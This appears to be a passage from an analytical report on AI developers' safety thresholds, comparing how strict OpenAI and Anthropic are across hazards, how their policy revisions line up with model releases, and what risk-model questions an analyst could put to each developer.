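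At $100 million per death, the middle estimate for OpenAI's weapons threshold, 780 deaths a year, is equivalent to $78 billion. In the invented cyber example, OpenAI acted at $40 billion of added damage, equivalent to 400 deaths, so it would be about twice as strict on cyberattacks. But California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion imply only $20 million per death. At that rate, $40 billion is equivalent to 2,000 deaths, and OpenAI would be stricter on weapons. An analyst should report a difference in strictness between hazards only if it holds at every reasonable exchange rate.

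Another check is how a company responds to new evidence. The analyst lists each revision, its direction, and what had just happened:

| Revision | Effect | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops the medium limit on releases | Less definite | Three months before its first High model |
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its security standard | Looser | The month it first applied that standard |
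| Anthropic drops the implied promise to pause | Looser | Before the situation it feared had arisen |
| OpenAI extends its monitoring of training | Stricter | Weeks after the Hugging Face attack |

A company that tightens its rules after alarming evidence and loosens them only after reassuring evidence is probably following its beliefs. If it loosens them without new evidence just as a model nears a threshold, cost or competition is a more likely explanation. Anthropic said it excluded insiders because it thought attackers were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through a stolen model. The analyst would need to know whether Anthropic had learned this recently.

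Timing alone is weak evidence, because companies revise often. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, so some revisions would coincide with important models by chance.

The most direct check is to ask each developer for its risk model. The analyst should send the same questions to all four companies:

1. How many people or groups do you expect to attempt this kind of attack each year?
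2. How much would a model just below your threshold raise their chance of success, compared with the tools of 2021?
3. How many deaths, or how much damage, would a successful attack cause?
4. What fraction of the added harm do you expect your safeguards to prevent?
5. When did you make these estimates, and what evidence would change them?

Ranges would be enough. The last question matters because a company could choose flattering estimates after deciding to release a model. Some answers might help attackers, but a company could share those answers confidentially with an outside reviewer, who would publish only whether the expected harm exceeded an agreed figure. Anthropic already has a procedure for sharing unredacted Risk Reports with reviewers.

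The analyst can then recalculate each threshold with that developer's own estimates. If OpenAI replied that it expected three times as many attempts a year as Anthropic did, that difference would explain the threefold gap estimated earlier between their weapons thresholds.
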